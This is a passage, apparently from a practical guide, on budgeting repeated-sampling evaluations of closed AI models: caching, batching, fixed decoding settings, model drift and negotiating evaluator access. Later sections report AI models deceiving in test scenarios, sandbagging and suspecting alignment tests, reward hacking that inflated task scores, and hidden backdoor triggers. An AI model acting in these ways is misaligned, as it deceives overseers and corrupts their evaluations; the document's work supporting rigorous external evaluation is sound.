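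To make good use of a five-minute cache, however, an evaluator has to run all the attempts at one task close together. If the service has problems for ten minutes, the resulting failures may then all fall on one task. Mixing attempts at different tasks spreads that risk but requires storing the prompts for longer. For the job with 100,000-token prompts, storing all 100 prompts every hour for 17 hours costs about $1,360. This seems a reasonable price for protection against a fault that could make a solvable task look impossible.

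Batch processing halves the price at all three companies. As long as the company runs the same model with the same settings, the estimate of p should not change, and the evaluator gets twice as many attempts for the same money. On Anthropic's Start tier, this raises the number of attempts at each of 100 tasks from 12 to 25, and the chance of seeing a success at p = 1% from 11% to 22%. Anthropic also applies the discount to cached input.

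Batches have their own limits. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, even on the Start tier, so the whole job would fit in a single batch if the account could pay for it. OpenAI limits the number of input tokens queued for each model. With prompts of 5,000 tokens, an account on OpenAI's Build tier can queue 600 attempts at a time, and an account on its Launch tier can queue 40,000. Google also limits queued tokens and allows at most 100 batch jobs at once.

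Batching works much better for single questions than for agents. Each request an agent makes depends on the result of the previous step, so an evaluator cannot submit them all in one batch in advance. For this reason, Anthropic gives no batch discount on the agent sessions it hosts.

The largest saving can come from dropping each task after its first success, as Meir and colleagues recommend. In the earlier Beta example, an average of about 161 attempts per task then gives the same coverage as 1,000. This cuts the cost of the job from $40,000 to about $6,400, or $3,200 in batch. But submitting a batch commits the evaluator to every attempt in it, so combining the two savings means sending attempts in rounds and removing solved tasks between rounds. The saving also depends on how able the model is, and there is none on tasks it never solves.

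Stopping early leaves coverage unchanged but inflates the observed success rate. For a task with p = 1%, the observed rate averages about 4.7%, because a success in the first few attempts gives a very high rate. Stopping early also distorts the subset-counting estimator, which assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts beforehand.

If the evaluator stops each task at its first success, the share of tasks solved by the k-th attempt is still an unbiased estimate of pass@k for any k up to the planned maximum. The beta-binomial fit also remains valid. To estimate p on one important task, the evaluator can continue until the second success and use 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts. This estimate is unbiased if they set no maximum. At p = 1% it takes 200 attempts on average, twice as many as stopping at the first success.

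Early stopping also makes verifier errors more damaging. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on the third attempt, the evaluator stops and never learns whether the model could have solved the task. It is therefore worth checking each success before dropping a task.

### Requests that fail

When a request exceeds a limit, the API rejects it with an error. OpenAI counts these failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that immediately resends the request uses up more of that limit. The company advises waiting at least as long as the error message specifies, adding a small random delay, and increasing the wait after each further failure. Google also counts requests that end in an error against the account's quota, but does not charge for them.

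Failed attempts are free, with a partial exception for long ones. Since 13 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, if a request for a Gemini 4 answer longer than 32,000 tokens times out, the customer still pays for the tokens that they can retrieve. An evaluator who runs many long attempts should budget for this.

When the API rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit, the model never attempts the task, so the request shouldn't count as a failure. If the API rejects 10% of requests and the evaluator scores them as failures, a true success rate of 1% will look like 0.9%. The evaluator can avoid this by resending those requests within the limits and counting only the attempts the model made.

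Attempts that break off midway are harder to score fairly. Long attempts are more likely to hit a time-out or a spend cap, and they may come mostly from the hardest tasks. Scoring interrupted attempts as failures makes the model look weaker than it is, while leaving them out can distort the result in either direction. An evaluator can rerun them from the start, but should still report how many broke off and on which tasks.

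## Work with decoding settings you cannot change

The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, depends partly on decoding settings such as temperature. Researchers who run open-weight models can tune these settings so that the models solve more tasks in the same number of attempts. External evaluators of the leading closed models mostly cannot, because the companies now fix the settings.

### What temperature, top-k and top-p do

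Suppose that a model is about to write the first token of a solution and has three candidates: A with a probability of 70%, B with 25% and C with 5%. Temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

new probability of A = A^(1/T) / (A^(1/T) + B^(1/T) + C^(1/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks it. A higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely.

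Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p starts with the most likely token and adds the next most likely until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. (This k and p are unrelated to the k and p in the formula for pass@k.) In the example, a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.9 both remove C, leaving A with 74% and B with 26%.

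In this example, every solution that begins with A is correct on the easy task, while only solutions that begin with C are correct on the hard one.

| Temperature | Success per attempt, easy task | Success per attempt, hard task | Pass@1 over both | Pass@10 over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.5% | 44% | 52% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 34% | 89% |

The lowest of these temperatures is best for one attempt, and the highest is best for ten. With a top-k of 2, no number of attempts would solve the hard task.

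Real solutions are much longer than one token, and a high temperature adds risk at every token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the solution, a 1,000-token solution stays intact 37% of the time. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 0.5%, the 37% falls to less than 1%. So past some point, raising the temperature lowers the success rate on hard tasks too.

### Why the best temperature can depend on k

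The usual explanation is that more attempts call for more variety. *CarBoN* (2025), a study of best-of-N sampling, compares sampling at a low temperature to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. In its experiments, the best temperature was higher for harder problems and for larger numbers of samples.

The comparison is apt at temperature 0, but variety among attempts does not help by itself. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) explains that for a single task with independent attempts, pass@k always rises with p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the temperature with the highest p is best at every k. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because different tasks have different best temperatures. With many attempts, the model solves the easy tasks at almost any setting, so the choice depends increasingly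 on the hard ones.

Jeong gives an example in which half the tasks are easy and half are hard. As the temperature rises from 0 to 1, success per attempt falls from 60% to 30% on the easy tasks and rises from 25% to 40% on the hard ones. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten, and it approaches 0.78 as the number of attempts, k, grows. In a second example with different numbers, the trend reverses, and the best temperature starts at 1 and falls towards 0.42. Jeong proves that if a higher temperature always helps harder tasks more, relative to their current success rate, then a small increase in temperature that improves pass@k at one k also improves it at every larger k. Experiments would need to test whether real models meet that condition.

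In many experiments, the best temperature rises with the number of samples. Jeong reports that the 2021 Codex paper, the source of the standard pass@k estimator, found a best temperature of about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 in one model. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) also found that higher temperatures can do better with more samples, although the best range changed little beyond 32 samples. The best temperature also tended to be higher for models whose training more closely matched the task, with correlations of 0.90 on MATH and 0.78 on MBPP. A single setting is therefore unlikely to suit every model or every task.

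The most detailed measurements come from Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They tested four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on programming, maths and questions about what people in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, and success rates were lower above and below it. The models failed some easy questions at temperature 0, but a little randomness was enough to move them off their wrong first choice.

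Orly and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the attempts among temperatures. This mixture did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they compared the mixture with a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts. Spreading attempts evenly over the range did slightly worse than careful tuning, but never badly, because some attempts were always near the right temperature.

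This kind of tuning takes many samples. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used 1,024 attempts per question at each of 12 temperatures. If Claude Opus 5.5 let users set the temperature, doing the same would cost about $4,900 per question, at the $0.40 per attempt calculated earlier.

### What the companies allow

Anthropic has removed control over decoding settings in stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept temperature or top-p, but not both in one request. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k causes an error from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards.

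The remaining control is the effort setting, which determines how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5 reasons at high effort by default, but users can turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, at medium effort by default.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can set temperature and top-p only if they set reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. On GPT-6.1 Terra, evaluators can use reasoning or control the temperature, but not both. Under the same rule, they cannot get token probabilities when a model reasons, so they can use only the sampling version of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method.

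| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One or the other | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Error if changed | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error if changed | High effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error if changed | Medium effort, always on |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Medium effort, always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Medium effort |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ignored | Medium level |
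| Gemini 4 Argon | Ignored or rejected, under Google's general rule | Medium level |

Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's models ignore the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and future generations will return errors instead. Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives the default levels. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a request also cannot ask for several answers at once, so each attempt needs its own request.

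Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends a temperature of 1.0 because Google optimised the model's reasoning for that value, and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse results on complex problems. This is a reason not to lower the temperature, but it doesn't address raising it for better coverage at large k. Anthropic and OpenAI state their rules without explaining them, though Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead.

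An API that ignores a setting can mislead an evaluator more than one that rejects it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 without warning, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error. An evaluator who tested five temperatures through OpenRouter would sample from the same distribution each time and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. An evaluator can check for this with 40 requests, sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the setting probably has no effect.

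### What fixed settings cost an evaluator

How much coverage an evaluator loses depends on how far the fixed temperature is from the best one for each question. Orly and colleagues define a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which p is at least half its highest value. Within that range, a hard question needs at most about twice as many attempts as it would at its best temperature. Outside it, the increase has no such limit. The range narrows as questions get harder, but only with the logarithm of the number of attempts they need. Evaluators with fixed settings are therefore most likely to miss the rare successes they are looking for, even if average coverage drops only slightly.

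The default effort level can hide more than the fixed decoding settings do, but evaluators can change it. A test program that doesn't set effort runs Opus 5 at high and Opus 5.5 at medium, so it may understate the newer model's improvement. Even at the same level, the two models are not equally matched, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn, especially at the top two levels. Anthropic recommends repeating any comparison of effort levels for each new model. For work that needs the greatest capability, it suggests testing the "max" level, but warns of diminishing returns and of overthinking on simple tasks.

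More effort also means fewer attempts for the same money. Suppose an evaluator has six million output tokens for a task. At medium effort, an attempt uses 20,000 tokens and succeeds 1% of the time, so 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At maximum effort, an attempt uses 60,000 tokens, so the budget allows 100. If these succeed 4% of the time, the chance rises to 98%, but if they succeed 2% of the time, it falls to 87%. When successes are rare, tripling the tokens per attempt helps only if the success rate also rises at least about threefold. A pilot on tasks of middling difficulty can show how the success rate changes with effort, although the pattern may differ on the hardest tasks.

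Defaults can also confuse a comparison between two versions of one model. Google Cloud lists a default thinking level of medium for Gemini 4 Argon and high for Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive. If the second version did better on hacking tasks at the default settings, an evaluator could not tell whether the cause was looser restrictions or more reasoning. Google Cloud also warns that a Gemini model may answer some requests without thinking at any level, so attempts with identical settings can differ in whether the model thinks at all.

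A provider's restriction on decoding settings can spoil a comparison. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models had trained on particular datasets. They asked each model for the next token of a document, with and without related documents placed before it. The added context tends to help with text that is new to the model and to interfere with text it has memorised. They set the temperature to 0 to get each model's top choice, but the provider's constraints forced them to use 0.6 for Kimi-k2.6.

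At that temperature, the tokens A, B and C from the earlier example would have probabilities of 84%, 15% and 1%. Two draws would differ 27% of the time even if the added context had no effect. In the team's tests on open models, context changed the top prediction at only about 10% of positions, so for tokens this uncertain, chance differences would outnumber real ones. The audit found no clear sign of contamination in Kimi-k2.6. But two DeepSeek models tested at temperature 0 gave similarly unclear results, so the higher temperature may not be the reason. Lau and colleagues call the audit exploratory and note the temperature difference when they discuss the result.

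### Other ways to vary the attempts

An evaluator who cannot change the temperature can still change the prompt. The nearest evidence that this might work comes from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, which compared temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 with varying only the first token of the model's reasoning. In two families of models, varying the first token gave higher coverage than the higher temperatures, most clearly at 8 to 32 attempts, and largely preserved pass@1. The higher temperatures sometimes matched its coverage at 64 attempts but usually lowered pass@1. This suggests that variety helps most at the start of the reasoning, where the approach is set.

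Evaluators cannot easily copy the method through an API, because it requires them to write the start of the model's output. Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards reject such a request, and so do Google's from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards. What they can do is ask for a particular approach in the prompt:

- For a geometry problem, some prompts can ask for coordinates and others for similar triangles.
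- In a search for software flaws, each prompt can name a different type of flaw.
- If the prompt contains worked examples, the evaluator can swap them between attempts, so that the model does not always imitate the same ones.

Asking the model for "a different approach" is less useful than writing a list of approaches before the test begins. The prompt for a fresh attempt doesn't include the earlier ones, so it doesn't show what to avoid. Including them would fix this, but the new attempt would then depend on them.

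Rewording alone is the least certain of these methods, since a model may treat two phrasings the same way. It can also make results worse. In Heelan's experiments, o3's success rate fell from about 8% to 1% with a longer prompt. An evaluator should therefore give a good share of the attempts to the best prompt found so far. Placing the variable part at the end of the prompt lets all the attempts reuse the same cached text.

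Jeong also describes earlier work that divides attempts among configurations, which can differ in temperature, model or language, and reports that a mixture can beat any single configuration. No company has removed the option of trying a task in several languages.

### What pass@k measures when prompts differ

With different prompts, each attempt has its own chance of success. Orly and colleagues give the formula for attempts at different temperatures, and it holds for prompts too:

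chance that all k attempts fail = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

Suppose that prompt A solves task X in 2% of attempts and never solves task Y, while prompt B does the reverse. If an evaluator makes 100 attempts per task with prompt A, the chance of solving X is 87% and the chance of solving Y is zero, so expected coverage is 43%. Fifty attempts per task with each prompt give a 64% chance of solving each task, so expected coverage rises to 64%. Mixing prompts is therefore a hedge for an evaluator who does not know which prompt suits which task, although prompt A alone would be better if only X mattered.

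The result then applies to someone who uses this set of prompts in these proportions. It is no longer comparable with a published pass@100 from a single prompt, and two models can be compared fairly only if both receive the same mixture. Adding new prompts halfway through again changes what the result measures.

Mixing prompts also means that a run of failures reveals less about each one. If 100 attempts with one prompt all fail, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 2.95%. If the evaluator splits the 100 attempts evenly over ten prompts and all fail, that bound applies only to the average success rate of the ten. Each prompt has failed only ten times, so the upper bound on its own success rate is 26%. Evaluators should report attempts and successes for each prompt as well as the total.

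### When the model changes during the test

Evaluators who run a test for weeks assume that the same model answers throughout, but the model's name gives them limited assurance of this. The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a release date. Newer identifiers such as claude-opus-5 do not, although Anthropic describes them as fixed. OpenAI also lists GPT-6 Astra's default version without a date. In 2025, OpenAI told developers to expect changes in behaviour between dated versions of a model.

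Behaviour can also change when the model has not. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its general setting for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It then began passing the setting on to Anthropic. If an evaluator was running a test with that setting at the time, the effort level would have changed partway through, even though the evaluator's code had not.

When safeguards lead Opus 5.5 to decline a request, the API can automatically retry it on another model if the user has enabled that option. These retries will mix two models' attempts, probably on the most sensitive tasks, so evaluators testing one model should keep the option off.

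Pooling results from before and after a change can give a figure that is wrong for both periods. Suppose p is 1% for the first 500 attempts and 0.2% for the next 500. The pooled rate of 0.6% implies a pass@100 of about 45%, but the true value is 63% before the change and 18% after it.

To catch such changes, an evaluator can repeat a small set of control tasks every day with the same prompts and settings. Tasks that the model solves about half the time are the most sensitive. Five such tasks, with 20 attempts each, give a daily success rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. Two days must differ by about 14 points before the difference is distinguishable from chance, so the check will catch a switch to a much weaker model but miss a subtle update. Mixing attempts at different tasks spreads the effect of a model update across the tasks, as it does the risk of service faults.

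## Compare the budget with the developer's and ask for more

A company that tests its own model pays its own computing costs rather than the list price, and it isn't bound by a spend cap or public rate limit. Its staff can also start months before release, on early versions that customers never see. An external evaluator can't match this, but can work out which differences affect the result and ask the company to reduce them.

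### What developers can run

OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task in its high-compute run on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries on average, that many attempts give a better than even chance of seeing it succeed.

Developers can now run far more than that. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent had written 80 tokens per second without a pause, they would have produced about 250 billion output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, those tokens would cost about $12.7 million, or 63 times the monthly cap on OpenAI's highest tier. The true output was probably lower because agents stop to use tools, but a customer would also pay for input tokens.

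Companies use some of this capacity for safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a test of about 52,000 prompts per model, drawn from a set of invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone. Half the prompts let the model reason first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice without reasoning and never with it. An evaluator who ran only 1,000 of the no-reasoning prompts would have had about a 93% chance of missing both cases. For the 26,000 prompts with reasoning, the 95% upper bound on the rate of deception is about 0.012% per prompt, for scenarios like those in the set.

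Developers also get attempts as a by-product of training and everyday work, and outsiders have no comparable source of data. Anthropic used AI tools to summarise part of the model's behaviour late in training, then had an older Claude model check every summary for warning signs. Its staff also used several early versions for ordinary programming, while another monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions.

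But a company that can make thousands of attempts per task doesn't always do so. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares several developers' testing methods, lists pass@5 results among Anthropic's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, five attempts have only a 5% chance of producing a success. On tasks like these, an outsider with 100 attempts could detect rarer successes than the developer's published test could. Evaluators should therefore compare the attempts per task in each test instead of assuming that the developer made more.

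Even tests of this size can miss very rare behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into one in a million of the programs it writes. A test of 52,000 programs would have about a 5% chance of including a flawed one.

### What external evaluators have received

The best-documented limit on external evaluators is time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists only testing periods that companies and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked only parts of it by hand, so individual entries may contain errors. The evaluators it covers include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI.

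| Model | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, including at least two to three days of attacks on the model |
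| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

A short window reduces the number of attempts more than its length suggests. If an evaluator needs two days to set up a test and fix its faults, a three-day window leaves one day for sampling, while a 20-day window leaves 18. The longer window is less than seven times as long but allows 18 times as many attempts.

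Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later, ahead of the model's release on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time, a problem that more tokens would not have solved.

Charnock and colleagues write in one place that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that external evaluators had one week. Anthropic says AISI started on Monday 22 September, and it released the model the following Monday, so AISI had at most five working days before release. Anthropic acknowledges that AISI and Apollo sent their summaries on "fairly short notice", and both called their findings preliminary or early.

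Limits on runs and tokens are much harder to document. The list by miclchen gives dates and durations but not these limits. An evaluator with a special account may have had less capacity than a customer or far more. In 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described the US and UK institutes' testing time only as "a limited period".

Some supposed limits are inferred from what a developer didn't mention. According to a commentary on an earlier release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. That may be right, but it is much weaker evidence than a date in a report. The commentary also cites a documented case in which Google DeepMind let external testers turn its safety filters down or off.

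### Whether budget is the main handicap

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the lack of internal access is a more basic problem than anything an evaluator could fix with more queries. They give three main reasons:

- A model accepts so many possible inputs that evaluators must guess which ones matter.
- Evaluators who see only the final output cannot study the model separately from its input and output filters.
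- The results depend on the evaluator's choice of prompts, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular five-word phrase. For any prompt without the phrase, p is zero, so repeating that prompt a million times will reveal nothing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible phrases, so even a developer with 10,000 agents couldn't find the right one by random sampling.

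White-box access lets evaluators use other methods. They can search for harmful prompts using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can bring out an ability that the model otherwise hides or refuses to use. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that its answers don't show.

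An example in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows how evidence other than the pass rate can change a conclusion. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately answer badly when high scores might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed something that thousands more correct answers would not have revealed. In 52% of those attempts, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control version.

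METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. A larger budget would have produced more of these false successes.

Internal access can also let an evaluator learn more from a small budget. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities reduce the variance of results, so an evaluator needs fewer samples. But they do not think one kind of access can fully replace another. A hidden trigger may be very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for someone who has all its training data.

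These arguments apply less to the tasks where repeated sampling works best. An evaluator looking for a software flaw already knows what to ask, and a tool can confirm each success. If the model finds the flaw once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 ordinary attempts will almost certainly reveal it without access to the weights. Casper and colleagues also draw on research with models whose internals were open. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026, so the benefit of those methods for closed models is still an extrapolation.

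The experience of state institutes also suggests that money is not always the main limit. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The institute could afford agent attempts of 100 million tokens, but it had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, a university group with $500 a month can test a released model for as long as it likes but soon runs out of money.

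UK AISI also reports that France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators with limited time, computing, access and expertise to begin by working out which results would affect a decision. For repeated sampling, this means choosing the few tasks on which a rare success would matter and giving them most of the attempts.

### What the EU Code and AEF-1 promise

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its rules for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign must involve qualified external evaluators, with some exceptions, and give them the same kinds of resources as internal teams:

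- **Compute:** evaluators get "adequate compute budgets", which must "allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs".
- **Access:** evaluators get "adequate access to the model", which can include "access to model activations, gradients, logits" where appropriate. (Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token.) Access also covers the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented".
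- **Time:** evaluators get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.

Only the last item contains a number. An evaluator who wants 1,000 attempts per task can cite the wording on parallel execution and re-runs, but the company can still argue that 50 attempts are adequate. The evaluator can also point out that the Code requires tests to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and lists rate limits among the things companies can adapt for this purpose.

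The exceptions could matter in practice. A company needs no external evaluator if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. It can also proceed without one if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio. Its access clause, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to miclchen, the standard also calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". "Sufficient" is as open to dispute as "adequate", but the clause ties access to the claim under test. If the claim concerns what an attacker could do in 1,000 attempts, access that allows only 20 attempts is insufficient.

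Charnock and colleagues try to make these words more concrete by proposing three access levels and matching each to a standard in the Code.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query early versions and versions without refusal training, read the reasoning, switch filters off | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, change the sampling method, see token probabilities and filter responses | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
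| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Most of the testing periods in the earlier table fall short of even AL1. METR's access to GPT-5 comes closest, because it began 20 business days before release. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies, because they expect it to pose little security risk and think existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle what remains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offered some of AL2's features before, when they let ordinary customers control some sampling settings. Those settings are fixed in the newest models, so evaluators now have to ask for control of them.

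The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own body, is more cautious. It says its members can use external assessments to complement internal ones "where appropriate".

According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU rule would let the European Commission examine a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and use every level of access that the company's own employees have. The institute supports the draft, partly because clear wording would reduce the risk of long legal disputes. The Commission's new powers would not in themselves help other evaluators.

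### Why companies limit access

Some requests for a larger budget need only modest computing capacity. The earlier example of 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks requires two billion output tokens. Spread over one day, that is about 1.4 million per minute, less than any Scale-tier customer of Anthropic can already use with Claude Opus 5.5. Limited capacity is a stronger reason to refuse before release, when the company may have set aside few machines for the model.

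Charnock and colleagues put more emphasis on the staff time needed to set up accounts, answer questions and oversee security. They suggest that companies appoint one contact person and follow a common standard, so that the two sides don't renegotiate the terms each time.

Security is a stronger reason for limits. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak ways around the safeguards. Token probabilities can also reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who connected and what they did.

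Such logs can conflict with the evaluator's need for privacy. The European Commission's text forbids companies to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. One compromise is to record the time and size of each request but not its text.

The same text lists output limits as a way to stop thieves from extracting an unreleased model's weights through an interface. Such a limit can be high enough for a large evaluation and still far too low for someone to copy the model quickly. Two billion tokens of text take up roughly eight gigabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

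A model may change during 20 business days of testing before release, so the results could describe a version that nobody will use. Anthropic found no significant differences between the late versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 it shared and the released model on the properties that the testers studied, which suggests that this risk can be small near the end of development. An evaluator can limit the risk by running the full test on an early version and repeating a small part of it on the final one.

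OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. If a realistic attacker can pay for only 100 attempts, success on the 50,000th doesn't show that this attacker would succeed.

That is a good reason to report the whole curve, but not to limit the evaluator to the attacker's budget. To bring the upper bound on success down to 5% for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs the roughly 58,000 failures per task calculated earlier. At $0.40 each, they would cost about $23,000 for one task and $2.3 million for 100. Few outsiders can pay that, so the case for free or discounted capacity is strongest when a test is meant to show that an attack is unlikely to succeed.

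### Terms to settle

Research credits pay for tokens but don't necessarily raise the rate limit, and a higher rate limit is of little use to an evaluator who has reached a spend cap.

| Form of help | What it relieves | Terms to settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Price | Expiry date, which models they cover, whether usage counts towards the monthly cap |
| Raised limits | Speed and spend cap | Tokens per minute, start and end dates, whether colleagues share the limit |
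| Free access before release | Price and late start | Exact model version, safeguards, how long the version stays available |
| Runs by the developer | Price and speed | Who chooses the tasks, number of attempts, full records of failures as well as successes |
| Legal protection | Risk of a ban or lawsuit | Permitted tests, treatment of user data, right to publish |

Having the developer run the attempts can be the cheapest solution, but it relies on trust, because the company could leave out unfavourable runs or learn the evaluator's private tasks. A weaker alternative is a formal statement from the company about its own results. Charnock and colleagues report that, for one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Full records would let the evaluator check such a claim and count the attempts.

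Money from the company under test can also threaten an evaluator's independence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment but accepts no payment that depends on the result. It also discloses the funding. It shares reports with developers in advance so that they can identify confidential information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund instead, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. It argues that philanthropic support is too unpredictable and too small. A common fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company. But the Forum represents the industry, so someone independent would need to control who receives the money.

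The European Commission's text sets more generous terms for released models than for unreleased ones. Signatories must give enough external evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also get the model's reasoning, where it is available. Models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators.

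Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing. This should rule out closing an evaluator's account over an embarrassing result. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The promise binds only companies that have signed the Code, so evaluators testing other companies' models should ask for similar terms in writing.

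### What to request and what to disclose

A request is easier to grant when it contains numbers and ties them to a claim. "More access for safety research" gives the company nothing to calculate. Before the test, an evaluator can ask for:

- **A number of attempts with a reason.** For example, 2,995 attempts at each of five tasks, because that many failures would rule out a success rate of 0.1% on a task with 95% confidence.
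- **The matching capacity.** At 20,000 output tokens per attempt, those 14,975 attempts need about 300 million output tokens. To finish in one day, the account needs about 208,000 output tokens per minute, plus enough input capacity and a high enough spend cap.
- **At least 20 business days** with a fixed, named version of the model, and a short repeat test if the company changes it.
- **The version with the fewest safeguards**, so that refusals do not count as inability.
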